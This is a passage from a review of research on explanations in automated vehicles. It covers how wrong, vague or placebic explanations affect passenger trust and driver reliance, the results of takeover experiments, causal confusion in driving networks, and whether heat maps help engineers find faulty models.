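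Some of the false descriptions would have caused a crash if the car had acted on them, such as an announcement of a left turn when turning left would have meant hitting something. Among the videos with a wrong action, these dangerous errors lowered satisfaction by a further 0.46 points and confidence in the driving by 0.45. Comfort fell by 0.38, which was not significant (p = 0.07), although the paper's discussion describes people as far less comfortable. The dangerous errors had no significant effect on whether people would rely on the car, perhaps because so few were willing to by then. This comparison is weaker than the main one because it compares different scenes, and those in which a wrong turn would cause a crash may have had more traffic.

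Kaufman and colleagues advise designers to get the description of the action right before they work on the reason. Some participants' comments support this advice, but the ratings do not. A wrong reason alone lowered average comfort by 1.11 points, and adding a wrong description of the action lowered it by only another 0.77. The smaller second drop doesn't show that reasons matter more, because ratings that are already low have less room to fall. The study cannot separate the effects of the two errors because no video paired a wrong description of the action with a correct reason, a combination the researchers thought implausible.

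The study also cannot show that accurate explanations help, because every group received explanations. For the same reason, it cannot test the researchers' suggestion that companies should deploy explanations they are confident in, or potentially none.

Two-thirds of the explanations each participant heard were wrong, and participants could compare versions of the same scene, so they had good reason to look for errors. A passenger who hears one wrong explanation in a hundred might react differently. The errors do not seem to have damaged participants' view of self-driving vehicles in general, since their overall trust did not change significantly between the start and the end of the session. However, they felt they understood less well why such vehicles make their decisions.

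These errors were also unusually easy to spot, because anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research finding that most people who see a flawed explanation for a correct AI decision try to make sense of the explanation rather than immediately doubting the decision. A passenger who is reading, or who can't see much in the dark, may keep trusting the car only because they haven't noticed the error.

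### Explanations that expose perception mistakes

*A Transparency Paradox* reports an experiment on explanations that truthfully expose mistakes in perception. Omeiza's group took 39 people aged 18 to 59 on three rides in virtual reality, each lasting four to five and a half minutes, and told them that each ride was in a different vehicle. The car obeyed the road rules and avoided collisions on all three. The researchers generated the announcements with their decision-tree explainer and then edited them to create three conditions:

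- **Vague explanations.** The car called pedestrians "road users", every other moving thing a "vehicle", and a traffic light a "traffic sign", without giving its colour.
- **Specific explanations with 5% errors.** One announcement in 22 was wrong. For example, the car might call another car a van. The researchers based this rate on published error rates for recognition software.
- **Specific explanations with 50% errors.** Twelve announcements in 24 were wrong. The car took a pedestrian for a cyclist, for example, and announced that it was moving because a traffic light was switched off when the light was green. The researchers intended this rate to be unrealistic.

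After each ride, participants answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, people felt significantly less safe with 50% errors than with 5% (p = 0.017). The difference in perceived safety between the ride with 50% errors and the vague ride was not significant, although the averages were about a point apart. People were significantly more anxious with 50% errors than on the vague ride (p = 0.003) or with 5% errors (p = 0.01). None of the three measures differed significantly between the vague ride and the ride with 5% errors.

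The finding on the wish to take over is doubtful. The paper reports that this wish was significantly stronger with 50% errors than on the vague ride, but the corrected p-value it gives, 0.017, seems to be uncorrected. The standard calculation from the published rankings reproduces the paper's corrected values for anxiety. For the wish to take over, the same calculation gives 0.017 before correction and about 0.05 after, just short of significance.

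Participants could also press a button on the steering wheel whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it an average of 4.9 times on the ride with 50% errors, compared with 2.3 times on the vague ride and 1.6 times on the ride with 5% errors. This evidence is useful because it was collected during the ride rather than in a questionnaire afterwards. One participant wrote that the errors left no time to look at the buildings because they felt they had to check the car's decisions. Others were unbothered, and a few praised the car for responding properly to obstacles even when it misidentified them.

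Each condition had its own route through the simulated town. The routes had similar features and the same kinds of events, but one may still have been more unsettling than another. As in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, there was no ride without explanations.

### Real mistakes, seen over several days

The Oxford experiment used artificial errors, and each person encountered them on only a few short rides. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed people mistakes made by real recognition software. They filmed ordinary drives through the German city of Ulm and ran two neural networks on the footage. One coloured in the vehicles, people and signs it detected. The other predicted whether each pedestrian would cross and showed the prediction as an icon above them. Fifty people in the United States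 watched a morning and an evening drive on each of three days, believing that the car drove itself.

Trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, although the mistakes continued. Yet ten of the 25 people who left comments complained that incorrect displays undermined their trust. "A statue was indicated as a person," one wrote. Another found that the software mistook many lights for signs at night.

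Jansen and colleagues argue that repeated exposure helped people form realistic expectations. The rise in trust does not show this, because everyone saw the display on every drive. Trust could have risen without the display, either through familiarity or because nothing went wrong on six drives in a row.

An earlier study by the same group, *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2024), did include videos without the display. Showing the software's imperfect detections did not significantly change trust, either among 76 people who watched prepared videos or among 22 who uploaded their own. However, people in the first group asked for more information when the car showed none.

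Displays can still change what people think of the car's abilities. Jansen and colleagues report that in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, by Colley, Rädler and colleagues, people who saw several kinds of information at once rated the car's recognition of pedestrians lower than people who saw none. If the recognition really was poor, the displays improved people's understanding of the car.

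### What vague wording hides

When a car announces a "road user" instead of a "cyclist", its passengers have less detail to check. One participant in the Oxford experiment felt less anxious with vague explanations because the car seemed to understand its surroundings better. But the car was no better at identifying what was around it, and the vague explanations only left out details that could have been wrong.

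Vague wording had no measurable advantage when there were few errors to hide. Perceived safety and anxiety were almost the same on the vague ride as on the ride with specific explanations and 5% errors, although 39 people are too few to rule out a small difference. About 15% of the comments on the vague ride called the explanations unintelligible and 13% called them vague, while nobody made either complaint about the specific ones.

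When the error rate was 50%, by contrast, specific explanations made people considerably more anxious than vague ones did. A company that chose its wording to keep passengers calm would therefore have the strongest reason to be vague when its perception software was performing worst, which is also when passengers could learn the most from the details.

Vague wording would hide fewer errors in a real car than it did in the experiment. Under the researchers' rules, a pedestrian is a "road user" and a bicycle is a "vehicle". If a car misclassified a pedestrian as a cyclist, these rules would make it announce a vehicle, and the passengers could see that this was wrong. The researchers avoided this problem by editing the vague announcements so that they were always correct. A real car has no way to identify which of its detections are mistaken, so it would need even vaguer words, such as "obstacle",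 to hide this kind of error.

A car could also vary its wording with its confidence, announcing a cyclist when it is fairly sure and "something ahead" when it is not. This would reflect its confidence more accurately than always using vague wording, but it may not reassure people. In a study by Peintner and colleagues, described in Jansen and colleagues' 2024 paper, people trusted a car less and took longer to interact with it when it displayed its confidence about pedestrian crossings.

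### Giving different people different detail

Omeiza's group calls the conflict a transparency paradox, because the detail that may alarm a passenger is useful to other people. A remote operator could learn from the car's mistakes when to step in, and a developer could use a log of specific explanations, matched to the scenes, to improve the perception software. A passenger in a Level 4 car can neither step in nor improve the software. The researchers therefore recommend adapting explanations to each group's needs. A passenger might hear that the car is stopping for a road user, while the log records that the software classified that road user as a cyclist, and how confident it was.

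More detail does not always help operators. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles to Support Remote Assistant's Understanding* (2025) warns that poorly chosen explanations can mislead people about what a system can do and make them trust it too much.

The main objection to separate levels of detail is that they let a company hide evidence of a car's poor perception from the people whose safety depends on it. Passengers cannot correct the car, but they can decide not to ride in it again, or not to put their children in it. Jansen and colleagues think manufacturers are unlikely to publicise the weaknesses of their software. They found that some people would rather not see the car's confusing internal workings, but they argue that this does not justify leaving out accurate displays of uncertainty (Jansen et al., 2025).

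This objection is strong, but announcements in the cabin are a poor way to prevent concealment. A passenger who notices one error in 22 announcements learns very little about the car, because that result is statistically compatible with a true error rate between about 0.1% and 23%. The company can measure the rate far more precisely from the logs of thousands of rides, and it can separate harmless mix-ups between cars and vans from failures to recognise a traffic light.

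Simple announcements for passengers therefore seem defensible only if somebody outside the company can examine the detailed logs and publish what they show. Omeiza's group moves toward this by asking for safety notes and reports on the vehicle's components, and for regulators to consider standards for the accuracy of perception. Passengers should arguably also be able to switch on the specific version, and the Oxford researchers list the lack of this choice as a limitation of their experiment.

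### Whether losing trust is a mistake

In both experiments, people thought less of a car that had driven without fault. This seems reasonable, because a half-minute video or a five-minute ride is very weak evidence that a car is safe. Even a dangerous car drives properly most of the time. An explanation can add information that the driving alone does not provide.

How much a wrong explanation should raise a passenger's estimate that the car has poor perception depends on where the error came from. Suppose a passenger believes that 10 cars in 100 have dangerously poor perception, and that these cars misname something on 80% of rides, while good cars do so on 20% (all invented figures). Over one ride in each car, 8 of the 10 poor cars and 18 of the 90 good ones will misname something. A passenger who hears a misnaming should therefore raise the estimated chance of being in a poor car from 10%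 to 8 in 26, or about 31%. But if the errors come from a separate sentence generator that makes them equally often in good and poor cars, the estimate should stay at 10%.

Passengers usually cannot know how a car produces its explanations, so it is sensible for them to lose some trust when an explanation is wrong. Kaufman and colleagues say the connection between explaining and driving may be "intuitive and correct". They suggest that a car could show separate indicators for its driving and explanation systems, to reassure people that it can still drive when an explanation goes wrong, but they acknowledge that this would mislead people if the two systems are connected.

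The type of error matters as well. Mistaking a car for a van rarely changes how the vehicle should drive, but mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist might, because cyclists usually move faster and turn differently. The announcement that a traffic light was switched off is the most worrying of the Oxford examples. Moving off was safe because the light was green, but a car that cannot recognise a green light may not recognise a red one. One participant wanted more control at traffic lights for roughly this reason, as they could tell better than the car whether a light was working. The researchers made sure the errors did not affect the driving, but passengers outside the study would have no such guarantee.

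People can also read too much into an error, particularly if the task looks easy to them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged an AI system less accurate after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. Mistaking a statue for a person looks alarming because humans can easily tell them apart, but slowing down for the statue delays the car by only a few seconds. A car that misses a person in the dark may kill them, and its passengers may never learn of the error because the car doesn't announce people it hasn't detected.

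## Whether people come to rely on the vehicle when they should

A change in people's trust in a car matters when it changes what they do. A driver who trusts the car more will usually leave more of the driving to it, which helps when the car can handle the situation but is dangerous when it can't. The danger is clearest at Level 2, where the driver has to supervise throughout. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, combined earlier studies and found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things with partial automation switched on. An explanation that reassured these drivers might make them look away even more, yet their higher scores on a trust questionnaire would be counted as a success.

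### Scoring reliance instead of trust

A simple score for reliance takes how often a person relies on the car when it would succeed, and subtracts how often they rely on it when it would fail:

$$R = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{car would succeed}) - P(\text{rely} \mid \text{car would fail})$$

Someone who relies on the car whenever it would succeed and never when it would fail scores 100 percentage points, while someone whose reliance is unrelated to the car's ability scores 0.

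In a hypothetical example, a car would handle 90 of 100 driving situations well and 10 badly. With no explanation, a driver relies on it in 60% of each kind. A persuasive explanation, such as a confident voice saying everything is under control, raises both rates to 80%. An informative explanation, which shows what the car has failed to detect, raises the rate to 80% where the car would succeed and lowers it to 20% where it would fail.

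| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies when the car would succeed (of 90) | 54 | 72 | 72 |
| Relies when the car would fail (of 10) | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 58 | 74 | 80 |
| Reliance score | 0 | 0 | 60 points |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 58 to 74, simply because the car usually handles the situation. But it also raises the number of failures in which the driver does nothing from six to eight. The driver relies on the car in 80 situations with the persuasive explanation and 74 with the informative one, and could easily report the same trust after both, so a trust questionnaire may not show the difference between them.

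The score gives needless and missed takeovers equal weight, although a missed one can kill someone and a needless one is usually only a small effort for the driver. Researchers also have to know what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. That is easy in a simulator, where they script the failures, but much harder on a real road.

### Explanations with no content

An explanation can be persuasive without containing any information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an older experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues. A researcher asked 120 people at a library copying machine for permission to go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because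 I have to make copies", which added no information.

Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Their 30 participants planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and showed the app's confidence level.

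Participants rated their agreement with a statement about trusting the algorithm on a five-point scale. The median rating was 3 with no explanation, 4 with placebic explanations (which give no real information) and 5 with real ones. All ten people in the placebic group agreed that the algorithm gave truthful information, compared with eight in the real-explanation group and three in the no-explanation group.

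The experiment also recorded whether people chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations did, compared with four out of ten people in each of the other groups. With such small groups, the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test). The salad was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong for the mother, so the choices can't give a reliance score. Choosing someone's lunch also carries far less risk than letting a car steer.

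Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with placebic ones, which sound like reasons but give no information, as well as with no explanation. Most of the driving experiments on trust compared an explanation with no explanation or with another explanation, so some of the trust they recorded may have come from hearing anything that sounded like a reason.

A later experiment separated reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice, though again not in a car. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants then saw answers from a supposed AI system, which the researchers had fixed to be right half the time, and could change their own. Half the participants also read "bogus" explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line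 of the lyrics.

When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people switched to its answer 11% of the time, with or without explanations. When it was wrong, they switched 9% of the time without explanations and 7% with them. The reliance score, which is the difference between these two rates, was 2 points without explanations and 4 with them, which is no real difference. Among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who read the bogus explanations reported slightly more trust (a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). The samples are too small to show that explanations affect trust and behaviour differently, but the results don't support using one as a measure of the other.

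### Preparing drivers for failures

Explanations can come before the drive, as a warning about what might go wrong. A team at Ulm University tested such warnings in the second of two simulator experiments, published in 2019. The team had first measured how trust changes without a warning.

In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. The researchers paused the drive after each overtaking manoeuvre and measured trust on a seven-point scale. Trust dipped when the car first asked the driver to take over, and then recovered. The car later malfunctioned for about half the participants. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. A second takeover request near the end lowered trust again, and it had not recovered when the experiment finished.

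The second experiment had 47 participants and no takeover requests. Before the main drive, about half of them learned why the car might malfunction (for example, glare from the white side of a truck could confuse its sensors) and experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car malfunctioned in the main drive, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people without this preparation, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those with it. Learning about the car's weakness did not significantly lower people's trust before the drive (5.19 compared with 5.33).

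The steadier trust may not reflect better calibration. People who took the warning seriously should arguably have trusted the car a little less from the start. Their steady ratings could also mean that the explanation made the failure seem unimportant. The groups whose car malfunctioned had only 11 and 12 people. The preparation combined an explanation with practice, so either could have produced the effect. The researchers measured trust by questionnaire, so the results don't show whether the prepared drivers watched the road more closely.

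People also adjust their trust without an explanation. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 people 30 videos of takeover situations, with a system that was 95%, 80% or 70% accurate. Participants' reported trust quickly adjusted to the system's accuracy, but their behaviour also depended on whether they had started out trusting it too much or too little. To be useful, an explanation would need to teach people something that experience does not, and change their behaviour as well as their reported trust.

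### Takeovers and awareness of the road

A Level 3 driver relies on the car to drive and to warn them when it no longer can. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) studied the warnings in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*. Their 30 participants, with an average age of about 25, each took two simulated drives of roughly seven minutes with a small humanoid robot that spoke for the car. The robot gave half of them only accurate information, while for the rest, one in every three pieces of information about an event was false.

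On the first drive, the robot explained what was happening and why in one message. On the second, it said only what was happening, and drivers could ask for more. Drivers could ignore its requests to take over, in which case the simulated car avoided the obstacle by itself.

False information delayed takeovers to an average of 2.45 seconds after the request, compared with 1.54 seconds for drivers who received accurate information (p = 0.037). At 100 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra time. Whether the robot gave its reasons at once or only on request made no measurable difference to takeover time (p = 0.91), although 18 of the 30 drivers preferred to hear them at once. Among drivers who received false information, top speed after the takeover was about 5 km/h higher when the robot gave its reasons at once than when it gave them only on request.

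The results on obedience are harder to interpret. On the first drive, the accuracy of the information did not significantly affect how often drivers took over when asked. On the second drive, drivers who received false information obeyed less often (p = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that immediate reasons led drivers to trust an unreliable robot too much.

That conclusion seems doubtful. The robot asked for a takeover when the automation had reached its limits, for example in fog or at roadworks, so obeying was the right decision even if some of the details were false. The experiment included no unnecessary requests, so it can't show whether drivers obeyed when they shouldn't have. The drive with immediate reasons always came first, so by the second drive, drivers had had more time to notice the false information. The whole result rests on nine ignored requests out of 240.

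The experiment also doesn't show whether explaining a takeover request is better than making it without an explanation, because every driver received at least some information about the event. Earlier driving studies don't answer this question either. In Körber's study, drivers heard the explanation only after the request. In Koo's, drivers strayed off the road less when they heard a reason for the braking, but they were already steering, so they weren't being asked to take over.

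Lack of time may be the main obstacle. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports an experiment in which people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. More information about the automation made their decisions more accurate. Their decisions were less accurate when they had 12 seconds for each instead of 25, and the extra information did not offset the loss. Drivers usually have less than 12 seconds to take over from a self-driving vehicle.

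Explaining the vehicle's reasoning may also make drivers less aware of the road. Taylor and colleagues cite reviews which found that when a system gives people under time pressure its reasoning as well as its plan and predictions, they trust it more but are less aware of the situation and perform worse. If this holds in cars, a takeover request should tell the driver what is ahead and what to do, and leave the reasoning for later. The road study by Kim, Yeo and colleagues found that displaying what the vehicle had perceived improved awareness, but its participants were passengers who did not have to take over.

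### Approving of the car's mistakes

An explanation may also make bad driving look reasonable. In *Cognitive Biases in User Interaction with Automated Vehicles* (2025), researchers at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany showed 34 people eight videos, each about 20 seconds long, of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software on real roads. They added written and spoken explanations of the manoeuvre to half of the videos. In four of the eight, the car did something wrong, such as turning into the wrong road or overtaking into oncoming traffic.

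Participants rated whether the car had behaved appropriately on a scale from −2 to 2. In the four videos where the car made a mistake, the average rating was −0.14 without explanations and 0.56 with them, a shift from neutral to mild approval. In the other four, the car did something that looked risky but was safe, and explanations made people less inclined to intervene. With explanations, people accepted both good and bad driving more readily, as would be expected if the explanations were merely persuasive.

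These results have several limitations. The paper does not report a separate significance test for the ratings of the four mistakes, although approval across all eight videos was significantly higher with explanations (p = 0.04). It gives the average wish to intervene in the safe videos as −2.06, which is below the bottom of the scale. Each video also seems to have appeared in only one version, so differences between the scenes may explain part of the effect. Participants rated the videos but could not intervene.

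Another part of the experiment suggests that an explanation can easily persuade people. Participants sorted 24 printed statements about automated driving into true and false, without knowing that half were false. They believed 71% of the statements that described how something works and 40% of those without such a description. The statements also differed in content, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

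In *Balancing transparency and control*, Peintner, Manger and colleagues (2025) consider how much detail an explanation should contain, focusing on how that detail affects users' perceptions of an automated vehicle. A change in perception need not lead people to rely on the vehicle more appropriately.

### Evidence from other kinds of automation

Researchers have run far more experiments on transparency, which means telling people how an automated system works, in fields such as military planning and industrial control than in driving. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 randomised experiments that met her criteria, of which 30 measured how well people performed a task. Her meta-analysis expresses each result as a difference in standard deviations and takes a weighted average, assuming that the true effect varies between studies.

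One of these analyses, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten comparable studies and found no grounds for concluding that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency might still help in some tasks and do harm in others. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias, but correcting for it would more likely shrink the average benefit than enlarge it, because journals tend to favour positive results.

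Other reviewers are more optimistic. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers 17 experiments and finds that transparency tended to help overall, though results varied by task and type of system. Later researchers also cite a larger meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately.

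A person can perform a task better because the display saves time, without getting better at spotting bad advice. The experiments on uncrewed vehicles are more relevant here because they measured how accurately people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, higher transparency improved accuracy and sped up decisions, but telling people to slow down and check the display when their trust was inappropriate did not improve accuracy. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found that greater transparency made people more accurate, but letting them choose how much information to see worked no better than a fixed setting. Carmakers therefore may not be able to solve the problem of how much to explain by adding a settings menu.

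### Explanations as a guard against overtrust

The best argument for giving drivers explanations is that they learn about rare failures too slowly from experience. A driver who has watched a car handle 300 situations without a mistake can be only 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 100. By then the driver has probably stopped expecting trouble. An explanation could expose a weakness before it causes a failure, as CW-Net's low "bike" reading did for Motional's safety driver. The uncrewed-vehicle experiments add some support by showing that people can use information about automation to reject bad advice.

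Explanations can help people rely on the vehicle when they should only if they change when the car is about to fail. A sentence generator whose explanations sound equally confident in every situation doesn't help the driver tell those situations apart, and may even do harm. Taylor and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Entin and Entin in which people used an automated assistant to recognise targets. Greater transparency led to the best performance when the assistant was reliable and the worst when it was not.

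The safety-driver evidence comes from one professional on a private track, with no comparison group. None of the driving experiments here shows that explanations guard against overtrust, because none recorded how often people relied on the car when it would succeed and when it would fail, with and without explanations.

| Study | Behaviour recorded | Compared explanations with none | Separated right from wrong reliance |
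|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues, nutrition app | Choice of meal | Yes | No |
| Spillner and colleagues, song contest | Switching to the AI's answer | Yes | Yes |
| Ulm University, driving simulator | None; trust ratings only | Compared detailed with minimal preparation | No |
| Taylor and colleagues, driving simulator | Takeovers | No | No |
| *Cognitive Biases in User Interaction with Automated Vehicles*, driving videos | None; ratings only | Yes | Only in ratings |

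A simulator study could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Drivers would receive real explanations, placebic ones or none while supervising a car that sometimes fails, and researchers would record when they intervened. It would be hard to make failures rare enough for drivers to relax but common enough to measure how they respond.

### Passengers deciding whether to ride

A passenger in a Level 4 car has no wheel to take, so the main decision about whether to rely on it comes before the journey. A good reliance score would mean that people ride when the car is safe and don't when it isn't. Explanations given during a ride can inform only the decision to ride again, and a few remarks about cyclists and traffic lights give little information about the chance of a crash. Crash rates over millions of miles would be more useful. The company also knows far better than its passengers when fog or roadworks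 make a trip unsafe, and a Level 4 car should not set off outside its approved conditions, even if the passenger is willing.

Passengers can also rely on a vehicle too little. Someone who refuses a safe robotaxi and drives home exhausted takes the greater risk. Even a placebic explanation, which gives no real information, does some good if it persuades this person to ride. But a company with a dangerous car could use the same explanation just as effectively.

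In their experiments, Jin's and Kaufman's teams recorded what people said about using a self-driving car, not whether they rode in one. A randomised robotaxi trial of the kind needed to measure trust could also test whether explanations persuade people to ride, by recording how often passengers book again with and without them. To learn whether explanations help people choose the safer car, researchers would have to compare services that differ in safety.

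## Using explanations to find faults and to argue that a vehicle is safe

An engineer looking for a fault has more time than a driver taking over, and can rerun the same few seconds of driving as often as necessary. Debugging usually goes through five steps:

1. Someone sees a failure, such as a car that does not brake for a pedestrian.
2. The engineer suspects a cause.
3. The engineer changes the suspected cause and nothing else, and checks whether the failure goes away.
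4. The engineer repairs the system.
5. The engineer tests it again, both in the scene where it failed and in others that the repair might have affected.

An explanation is most useful at step 2, where it can narrow the list of possible causes. It can also help at step 1, as when CW-Net's low "bike" reading exposed a weakness in the planner while the car was still stopping for cyclists. It cannot replace step 3, because a plausible cause may not be the real one.

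### A car that brakes because its brake light is on

Causal confusion is a well-known fault that shows how these steps fit together. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying human drivers. Its camera images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls this the latching problem, because the network latches on to traces of its own earlier actions.

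Tests on recorded driving can easily miss this fault. In an invented example, a recording has 1,000 frames and five stops, and the driver brakes for 20 frames at each stop. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A network that brakes only when the light is on is wrong on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, which makes ten errors and an accuracy of 99%. If the same network drives the car, the light starts off and stays off, because the network never brakes.

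The dashboard car is an illustration, but similar faults occur in practice. De Haan and colleagues report an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, in which only one of two networks was given the car's past positions. That network predicted held-out human driving better but drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4 for the other network, although the results varied widely between runs.

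If an engineer made a heat map for the dashboard network while the car was braking for a pedestrian, it would probably highlight the light, which would be a good lead. But the map might also highlight the pedestrian, and it would not show whether the network would still brake without the light. The engineer can test this by editing the recording to change the light and the pedestrian separately.

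| Light | Pedestrian ahead | Sound network | Network that copies the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | Drives on | Drives on |
| On | Yes | Brakes | Brakes |
| On | No | Drives on | Brakes |
| Off | Yes | Brakes | Drives on |

Ordinary recordings consist mostly of scenes like those in the first two rows, where the networks behave identically. Their behavior differs in the edited scenes in the last two rows.

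*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the difference between seeing the light on and switching it on in the notation of causal inference. For the human driver,

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) \approx 1, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake}).$$

The first expression means that when the light is on, the driver is almost always braking. The second means that if somebody else switches the light on, the driver brakes no more often than usual. A network trained only on recordings learns the first relationship, but it needs the second to drive safely.

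The repair in this example is to cover the dashboard in the training images and train the network again. This is harder when nobody knows which input to hide. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to work with any combination of its inputs hidden. They looked for the best combination either by letting different versions drive or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the versions disagreed. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, and *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) criticizes the method because its complexity grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An explanation could help by suggesting which inputs to hide first.

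The engineer then has to let the repaired network drive in a simulator or on a test track, because the faulty one also scored well on recordings. Hiding the light may not be enough. If the network receives several past frames, it can still detect from the car's falling speed that the car was already braking.

### Whether people notice a faulty model

The best-known experiments on whether explanations reveal such shortcuts used image classifiers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network sorted them with 97% accuracy. Heat maps correctly highlighted the background.

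The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, a model's predictions and one of three kinds of heat map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 when the model was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on the background.

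People more firmly rejected models with other faults, such as one trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heat maps. That seems slightly too harsh for the background fault, since two of the three median ratings fell by two points and most participants noticed that the map highlighted the wrong part of the picture, though some of them still recommended the model.

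A larger experiment included a group that saw only predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned only some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. The table gives median ratings on the same five-point scale.

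| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. These scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user names, so someone must first think to test for the dashboard light. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, so participants doubted the model but did not reject it. That might be enough for an engineer who can then test the model, but the participants could only rate it. The training images did not help, since people who saw them gave every model the same median rating.

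The researchers also compared the explanations automatically, using medical X-rays as well as pictures of dogs. Heat maps often highlighted a hospital's tag on an X-ray even when the model did not rely on it. An engineer misled in this way could waste time trying to fix a driving network that already ignores the dashboard light. The maps also did not reliably show when a model relied on a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

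Later work has not settled the question. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare explanations. *iNNspector* (2024) tested a visual debugging tool with four participants. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered irrelevant in six debugging sessions. Neither user study involved driving, and both were too small to measure how much explanations improve debugging.

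### What engineers use on driving software

Published methods for debugging self-driving vehicles rarely use explainable AI. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) searched for research published between January 2015 and February 2025, screened 2,000 results and kept 15 papers. Only one of the 15 relies on an established explainable-AI method, using Shapley values to explain a model that decides when to change lanes.

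Most of the other methods use logs, replay, simulation or automated causal analysis. One saves the software's exact internal state at the moment of failure so that an engineer can reload it and step through the code. Another changes the output of individual modules in a simulator to find the message that led to a traffic violation.

The 7% figure comes from a review that deliberately left out general research on explainable AI and systems made entirely of learned networks. The reviewers did accept explanations of why a model had made an unsafe decision, so the low figure suggests that few researchers have tried to explain actual failures in modular systems. The figure doesn't show that explanations fail when engineers use them.

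| Tool | What an engineer can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | What each module received and sent | Slow to read; a single network has few internal messages to record |
| Replay | Whether the same software fails again, and at which step | Cannot show how traffic would have responded to a different action |
| Simulation | Whether the failure goes away when something changes | May differ from the road, or give different results when repeated |
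| Explanations | A possible cause, including one inside a learned network | May be wrong, so needs a test by replay or simulation |

Logs, explanations and simulation work best together. Logs from a modular car can show that perception detected a pedestrian and the planner did not brake, but if the planner is a neural network, the logs may not show why. An explanation could then suggest what to change in the next simulation.

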